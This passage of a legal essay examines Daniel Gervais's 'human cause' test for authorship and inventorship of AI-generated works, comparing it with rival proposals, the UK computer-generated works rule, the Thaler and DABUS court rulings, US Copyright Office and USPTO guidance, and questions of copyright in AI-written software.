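Denicola's rule would be much easier to apply, because a court would only have to find out who started the process. But it would give someone who types "sunset over a lake" the same copyright as a painter who spent a month on the scene. Gervais mentions a professor in France who claims to have written a million books with software and would presumably be the author of them all under this rule. The rights would block less than they seem to, since another person could still produce a similar book without copying. Even so, it is hard to see what the public would gain from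 them.

Britain has had a similar rule since 1988. If a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work without a human author, the law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author. The UK government says this will usually be the person who wrote the prompt if the work comes from a general-purpose AI system. The right lasts 50 years from the work's creation, not the 70 given in Gervais's article. Authors Alliance's *The UK’s Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (2025) adds that the person treated as the author gets no moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection to a work, such as the right to be named.

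Ministers hoped in 1988 that the rule would encourage investment in artificial intelligence, and they also had weather maps and statistical data in mind. The rule has always been awkward. Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, asked what justified it and how it fitted with the requirement of originality. The conflict with originality has grown since the rule came in, because British courts now require an original work to reflect its author's creative choices and personal touch, while the rule applies only where there is no human author. The government doubts that a court would therefore treat the rule as meaningless, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but no case law shows how the rule and the originality requirement fit together.

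In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the rule unless evidence of its value emerged, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI assistance. In the consultation's online survey, 78% of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping the rule, though many responses came from the creative industries. The rule still appears to be in force. On October 13, the chair of the Commons culture committee wrote in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it intended to take. British experience gives Denicola's proposal little support, because the country adopted something close to it and, after 38 years, the government found minimal evidence that anyone uses the rule.

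### The human cause test

Gervais proposes that courts decide authorship by asking who caused a work's originality. He calls this "originality causation" in the article, and he later extended the idea of a human cause to patents. The court looks only at the particular work, so if a human made the choices in a painting, it doesn't matter that the system can produce paintings autonomously.

A court would first ask whether the computer was merely a tool, in which case the user is the author. It would disregard random or purely functional choices, whoever made them. It would then identify the choices that make the work look original and trace each one to its source. Choices that come from the programmer's code or the user's instructions count if they show up directly in the output, but the machine's own choices don't. If the machine made all or almost all of these choices, the work is past the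 autonomy threshold and belongs to the public domain. If the choices are mixed, the human gets copyright in the human part.

Gervais applies the test to three situations, and thinks the most likely lawsuit is over a text, picture or piece of music that a machine produced on its own. *Artificial Authors* (2024) describes a good example. In 2017 Ross Goodwin connected a camera, a GPS unit, a microphone and a clock to a laptop in a Cadillac and drove with friends from Brooklyn to New Orleans. An AI program turned the sensor data into a novel about the trip. Goodwin's choice of equipment and journey greatly influenced the book, but he did not choose its sentences. Under Gervais's test, most of the text would probably be free for anyone to use. Denicola would presumably treat Goodwin as the author.

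The result is less clear for AARON, a painting program that Bridy discusses in *The Evolution of Authorship*. Harold Cohen, an art professor, began writing its code in 1973 and spent the next thirty years refining how it handled colour and form. AARON generates its pictures autonomously, so Cohen did not choose the details of each one. But he wrote the rules behind them, and a viewer might recognise his taste in every picture. Gervais requires the programmer's choices to appear "directly" in the output, which could support either answer. A court would have to decide how specific a rule must be before its result counts as the programmer's choice.

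The second application is photography. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that a portrait of Oscar Wilde was original because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume, accessories and lighting. Gervais contrasts this with the security camera that took the last known picture of Princess Diana. An English court refused protection on public interest grounds, but he thinks it should instead have found that nobody made a creative choice, since the camera was probably positioned for security. Photos from a drone that picks its own angles would be unprotected for a similar reason. A photographer who composes a scene and sets a timer would still be the author, because the photographer still makes the creative choices.

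For works that a person and a machine make together, Gervais draws on joint authorship disputes, in which courts already separate contributions. The machine can't be a co-author, so its share enters the public domain, much as if a novelist had included passages from an out-of-copyright book. He therefore sees little benefit in Denicola's promise that courts wouldn't have to distinguish assisted works from generated ones. But passages from a book are easy to identify because the book exists separately. When a writer and a chatbot have rewritten the same paragraph six times, it may be impossible to separate their contributions clearly.

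### A prompted and edited image

Suppose an illustrator needs a cover for a novel. She asks an image generator for a lighthouse in a storm, seen from the sea, in the style of an oil painting. She rejects thirty-nine versions, changing her instructions as she goes, and keeps the fortieth. She then repaints the sky by hand and adds a woman at a window.

The sky and the woman are the simplest part. The illustrator chose their shapes and colours, so she has copyright in them if her changes are more than trivial. The US Copyright Office took a similar position on creative modifications in January 2025.

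Her prompt is harder to assess. It called for a lighthouse, a storm and a view from the sea, but these are ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The generator determined the outline of the rocks, the curl of each wave and the way the light falls, and under Gervais's test those choices belong to nobody. If she had sketched the composition first and the generator had followed her sketch, much more of the picture would be hers. A very long prompt might have the same effect, but the test sets no required level of detail. In one case, a Chinese court thought that a user had determined enough of an image through prompts to deserve protection.

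Choosing the last of the forty attempts took judgment, but it would not make the illustrator the cause of the picture's details. Courts accept that selection can be creative when someone compiles an anthology, but the copyright covers the collection, not the poems inside it. By the same reasoning, she could claim an original arrangement of twenty generated pictures in a book. She has a better claim to the corrections she made along the way. If she told the generator to move the lighthouse to the left and tilt the horizon, and it did so, she made those choices even though the software carried them out.

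A rival could therefore copy the rocks and waves from the published cover but not the woman or the repainted sky. Denicola's approach would give the illustrator copyright in the whole picture, which is simpler and, after so much work, may seem fairer. Gervais's test protects only the parts she can trace to herself. A court can't identify those parts from the finished image alone, so she would need her prompts, drafts and editing files as proof. Applicants for US copyright registration must disclose any significant AI-generated material and describe what the human contributed, but someone who passes off a generated picture as entirely handmade may be hard to catch.

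## Human cause, second-degree rights and the rulings on machine authors and inventors, 2021 to 2026

Scientists who use AI can face a problem similar to the illustrator's difficulty in proving which parts of a picture are hers. If a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the system supplies one, it is unclear whether she has invented anything. Gervais (2023) extended his copyright test to such cases in *The Human Cause*, a chapter in a handbook edited by Ryan Abbott, who leads the campaign to have machines recognized as inventors.

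### What counts as a human cause

In his chapter, Gervais rejects copyright in machine output as "doctrinally unsound and normatively unjustified", meaning that it fits neither existing law nor the law's purposes. He is less firm about patents, doubting only that inventions without a human inventor need them. For both rights, he proposes that courts look for a human cause of the work's originality or the invention's inventiveness.

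Almost everyone connected with a machine helps cause what it makes, so the idea of human cause needs narrowing. Gervais (2023), in *Pour la cause*, an article on Canadian copyright law, gives the example of Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power company. A computer would produce nothing without electricity, but nobody would call the company an author. Lawyers call this kind of contribution a "but for" cause. In accident cases, courts also look for a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm to justify holding somebody responsible. Gervais wants a similarly close link before anyone gets a right. Written Description's *Shyam Balganesh Causing Copyright* (2016) explains that Shyamkrishna Balganesh had already proposed using both kinds of cause in copyright law, and Gervais credits him.

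Gervais warns courts against rewarding a person too remote from the output, and against assuming that somebody must own the output when possibly nobody should.

Gervais borrows the idea of causation from accident law, but it helps his argument less than it seems to. Someone who sets a dog on a neighbour is responsible for the bite, even though the dog chose where to bite. By the same logic, a user who asks an AI for a picture of a lighthouse in a storm has caused the resulting picture. Gervais avoids this result by asking who caused the picture's originality, not who caused the picture. But then his argument rests mostly on the old rule that copyright protects expression and not ideas, and causation mainly gives him terms for stating it.

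The test adds more in patent law, where an inventor is the person who conceives the invention by forming a definite idea of the complete, working solution. In *Second-Degree Intellectual Property*, Gervais (2024) distinguishes people who find a problem from people who solve it. A chemist who describes a disease and asks an AI system for a molecule has only posed a problem, even if she then asks it to try another angle. If she proposes a molecule herself and has the system test it, she may well be the inventor. Gervais adds that the human contribution should be directly connected to the inventive step.

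Much research falls between these cases. The chemist may suggest a family of molecules, let the system pick one, and alter it after a failed experiment. When human colleagues invent something together, American courts don't require them to contribute equally, and a contribution to one claim is enough to make someone a joint inventor. If courts applied that rule to machines, a small human contribution might support a patent on something the machine mostly devised. Gervais quotes the rule but doesn't explore this consequence.

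### The exchange with Matt Hervey

In *AI and copyright in 2022*, published by Wolters Kluwer in early 2023, the lawyer Matt Hervey described the new image generators, predicted debates over whether they were tools or autonomous creators, and listed the few places that expressly protect computer-generated works: Hong Kong, India, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

Gervais responded on February 16 in *AI and Copyright: A Reply to Matt Hervey*. He thought the post made opponents of protection sound as if they were defending a losing position. He saw no shortage of investment for copyright to remedy in machine-made text, music or images. He also repeated his argument about liability.

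Hervey replied two days later that he hadn't meant to suggest protection was likely. He expected the law to change slowly, if at all, and thought generative AI might remove any need for such monopolies. He also doubted that the British rule had survived the later change in the standard of originality. Gervais had read more advocacy into the survey than it contained, and the two men largely agreed on the main question.

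They did differ over what foreign laws prove. Gervais believed that most, and perhaps all, of the countries protecting computer-generated works had legislated before modern AI arrived, so their choice is weak evidence of what a parliament would do now. Hervey mentioned a newer example, Ukraine, which since January 1, 2023 has given such works a special right separate from copyright. Ukraine is only one country, but its law shows that legislators can protect machine output without calling anyone its author. Bristows' *Copyright in AI generated outputs* raises a similar possibility, a "copyright-lite" right reduced to reflect how easily machines generate such works. A right of this kind avoids Gervais's objections about authorship but doesn't answer his economic question of what the public would get in return.

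### First-degree and second-degree rights

In the 2024 article, Gervais argues that all earlier copyrights and patents were first-degree because at least one human being directly caused what was original or inventive, however sophisticated the tools. A song composed by a machine that people built and trained is one step further from a human cause, so a right in it would be second-degree. If another machine had designed the composing machine, the distance would grow again, as it does between cousins.

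A person who works with a machine can still have first-degree rights. For example, if a novelist has an AI system translate her book, her creative choices survive in the translation. The second-degree question applies only to the part that no human caused.

Gervais approaches that question by imagining that all humans have died and AI systems go on granting patents and copyrights to one another. He doubts that anyone would say this fulfilled the US Constitution's aim of promoting progress, and infers that progress means human progress. The inference is sound, but it shows only that people must benefit, not that they must do the creating, since a patient benefits from a good drug whoever designed it. Gervais allows for this by weighing the effects on humans both as users and as producers.

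He finds the balance easy to strike for copyright, because music services can generate thousands of songs, drop the ones listeners skip and keep the rest without any promise of exclusive rights. He calls the idea of rewarding this computation "sweat of the chip", after the rejected doctrine that hard work alone earns copyright. In 2025 he discussed AI's effects on music in an interview for WNXP's *If AI in music sounds like sci-fi*.

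Gervais is agnostic about second-degree patents because he says he doesn't have the data to settle the question. A machine might find a drug that human researchers would have missed. It might also produce tens of thousands of minor variations for patent trolls to exploit. He would refuse these patents until somebody shows that society would be better off with them. Supporters could do so by showing that too little money goes into AI and that more would bring public benefits. Gervais considers the first point particularly hard to argue, and cites an estimate that generative AI start-ups raised about $15 billion in the first half of 2023.

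That figure is good evidence that companies will build AI systems without owning the output, but not about medicines, which also need costly clinical trials. Gervais raised that problem in 2019 and should have given it more weight in his later argument.

### Abbott's case for equal treatment

In comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office, Abbott defined an AI-generated invention as one for which the AI would count as the inventor if it were a natural person. He argues that the law should treat such inventions like inventions made by people. Under his proposal, the application would list the machine as the inventor, but the machine's owner would hold the patent, and the prospect of owning patents would encourage companies to build and use inventive systems.

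Naming the machine would also stop people from taking credit for inventions they didn't make. Gervais grants this, giving the practice "an A for honesty". He expects many applicants to name humans who are not the real inventors, which could invalidate their patents and bring a wave of lawsuits. This is a drawback of his position, because a company that admits a machine did everything gets no patent, and the patent office sees only the application.

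Gervais and Abbott are closer on the inventive step. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott argues that once the average worker in a field uses inventive machines, the law should assume that its skilled person does too. Otherwise ordinary workers could routinely patent whatever their software suggested. Gervais also accepts that common AI tools may make the inventive step harder to satisfy. If courts applied Abbott's standard strictly, most machine output would be obvious and few machine inventions would get patents under either view.

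The remaining dispute is over the rare invention that would surprise even a skilled person with good AI tools. Abbott's argument is stronger here, because Gervais's fear of trivial patents doesn't apply to such an invention. But Abbott's standard would be hard to administer, because an examiner would need to work out which AI systems people in the field were using on the filing date and what those systems would have suggested.

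### Thaler's picture in the American courts

Abbott and the computer scientist Stephen Thaler took the question to court in many countries. *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* (Blaszczyk, 2024) criticises this campaign. Their copyright case concerned *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that Thaler tried to register in 2018. He named his "Creativity Machine" as the author and stated that it had made the picture autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture in 2019 and again in February 2022.

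Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal in August 2023. She treated human creativity as essential to copyright and observed that non-human actors do not need exclusive rights as an incentive. Gervais gives both reasons in *The Machine as Author*.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the result on March 18, 2025, but for narrower reasons. Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which is written for authors who can own property, have a lifespan and may leave heirs, none of which is true of a machine. The court didn't decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. It rejected Thaler's work-made-for-hire argument because, as Reed Smith's *DC Circuit affirms AI cannot be author under Copyright Act* explains, the human-authorship requirement covers those works too.

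Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, since he had built the machine. The court held that he had waived this argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). It therefore left open whether someone who makes and uses an AI system can be the author of its output, a gap that Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls crucial. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that the Court followed the Solicitor General's advice, although people on both sides of the debate had asked it to clarify the law. *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) points out that the refusal is not a ruling on the merits.

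The appeals ruling supports Gervais's conclusion about machines but not his test. Millett didn't trace any creative choices to their source, so a later court could follow her and still accept Denicola's view that the person who sets the computer to work is the author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-authorship requirement will have little practical effect because people can name themselves as authors. Naming a person as the author would not be enough to meet Gervais's test.

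The courts reached the same result as Gervais, but that does not show that he influenced them. The Copyright Office had adopted the human-authorship requirement in its manual by 1973, long before he first wrote on the subject.

### The Copyright Office on prompts

The Copyright Office came much closer to Gervais's reasoning in its January 29, 2025 report on copyrightability. It concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control over the output to count as its authors, because prompts mostly convey ideas and the system determines how those ideas are expressed. The Office compared repeated prompting to rolling the dice again, since the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over any of them.

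The Office would protect human expression that remains perceptible in the output, such as a drawing that the user uploaded, as well as creative arrangements and modifications. It had already divided a work this way in February 2023, when it kept the registration of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* for the text and arrangement but excluded the images made with Midjourney. It also found no good case for a new right in machine output. On all these points its analysis resembles Gervais's, though it puts more emphasis on how much control the user had than on who made each choice, which is Gervais's focus.

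The two questions can have different answers, as when a photographer controls when the shutter opens but not the shape of a breaking wave, and still gets copyright in the photograph. Gerhardt (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Copyright and AI?*, accuses the Office of refusing to engage with AI's creative possibilities and proposes a test of creative control that would be more open to AI-assisted works. She warns that the current position may lead people who use AI as a creative tool to give up on registration. In Harvard Law Today's *Copyright law ‘struggling’ to parse AI’s ascendancy* (2026), Rebecca Tushnet argues that the confusion arose because the law has put off hard decisions about machine-assisted works for nearly 250 years.

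### DABUS and the patent courts

The patent cases concerned a food container and a flashing light that Thaler attributed to DABUS. Sun (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, describes how the American and European patent offices declined to recognise the system as an inventor. Thaler then lost in the higher courts as well.

| Tribunal | Date | Why DABUS could not be the inventor | Position of humans who use AI |
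|---|---|---|---|
| European Patent Office, Legal Board of Appeal | December 21, 2021 | The European Patent Convention requires a person with legal capacity | The board knew of no case law preventing a machine's user or owner from claiming to be the inventor |
| US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | August 5, 2022 | The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which normally means a human being | Undecided |
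| UK Supreme Court | December 20, 2023 | The Patents Act 1977 requires a natural person | The result might have differed if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and DABUS his tool |
| German Federal Court of Justice | June 11, 2024 | Only a natural person can be an inventor | Thaler could name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS |

The American, British and European decisions match Gervais's view of the existing law, but their reasoning is different. The judges interpreted statutes and did not ask whether a human had caused the inventive step. They did not need to, because Thaler insisted that no human had invented anything. The British judges also rejected his fallback argument that owning DABUS gave him a right to its inventions, and said they were not deciding whether the law ought to protect such inventions. In the United States, the Federal Circuit had already written in 1993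 that only natural persons can be inventors.

The German ruling is the hardest to fit with Gervais's approach. The court thought that some human preparation or influence lies behind everything current systems invent, and that this is enough to make a person the inventor. Gervais would regard much of that influence as only a "but for" cause, like Hydro-Québec's electricity. As he recommends, Germany refuses to list machines as inventors, but it may grant patents he would call second-degree.

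American practice has moved in the same direction. On February 13, 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that applied the test for joint inventors and asked whether a human had contributed significantly to each claim. It withdrew that guidance on November 28, 2025. The new version, as Li (2026) explains in *The human denominator*, reaffirms that only humans can be inventors and treats AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment. Examiners now ask the traditional question of whether a person conceived the invention, and no longer use the joint-inventor test to compare a person's contribution with a machine's.

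Gervais also starts from conception, the same legal standard, but he wants courts to separate the human contribution from the machine's, and the 2024 guidance was better suited to that. If the chemist reads the system's answer and understands at once that the molecule will work, she has a definite idea of the complete invention in her mind. Gervais would say that the machine had already produced the invention. Examiners who regard the machine as a piece of equipment have little reason to ask whether it did. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, which may still have to answer that question when a competitor challenges her patent.

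### Software with uncertain copyright

Computer code is the best available test of Gervais's claim that machine output needs no new right, because the software industry is rich, relies heavily on copyright and has adopted AI very quickly. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) collects figures on how much new code AI generates. Google reported in 2026 that the share at the company was 75%, up from 25% in 2024. OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at about 80%. One estimate for new code in general is around half. The methods behind these figures vary, but even if the share were only a quarter, a great deal of software would have doubtful copyright protection.

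Guadamuz writes that if nobody owns this code, that would affect licences, company valuations, mergers and funding rounds. He considers whether the law must change and suggests that existing law may be able to cope. He also cautions that the popular belief that AI works have no copyright comes largely from American cases.

Companies that let AI write their software are already documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. Gervais's test would require such records, but they won't always help. An engineer who specifies what a program should do has contributed an idea, and copyright protects neither ideas nor choices dictated by function, even when humans make them.

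Companies keep generating code although they may not own it, which supports Gervais's view that copyright in the output isn't a necessary incentive. But secrecy protects much commercial software, which runs on the company's own servers, where customers can use it without seeing the code. The evidence therefore shows that these companies can manage without a new right while they can keep their code secret. That secrecy also prevents other programmers from learning from the code.

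Open-source software is more exposed because its developers publish their code and so can't fall back on secrecy. Many of them use copyright to set conditions on its use. A common condition is that anyone who distributes a modified version must share its code on the same terms. If an AI system wrote the program and no human choices remain in it, a company could distribute an improved version without sharing its code. The developers might still publish, since many write software for reasons other than exclusive rights, but they would lose their legal means of keeping later versions open.
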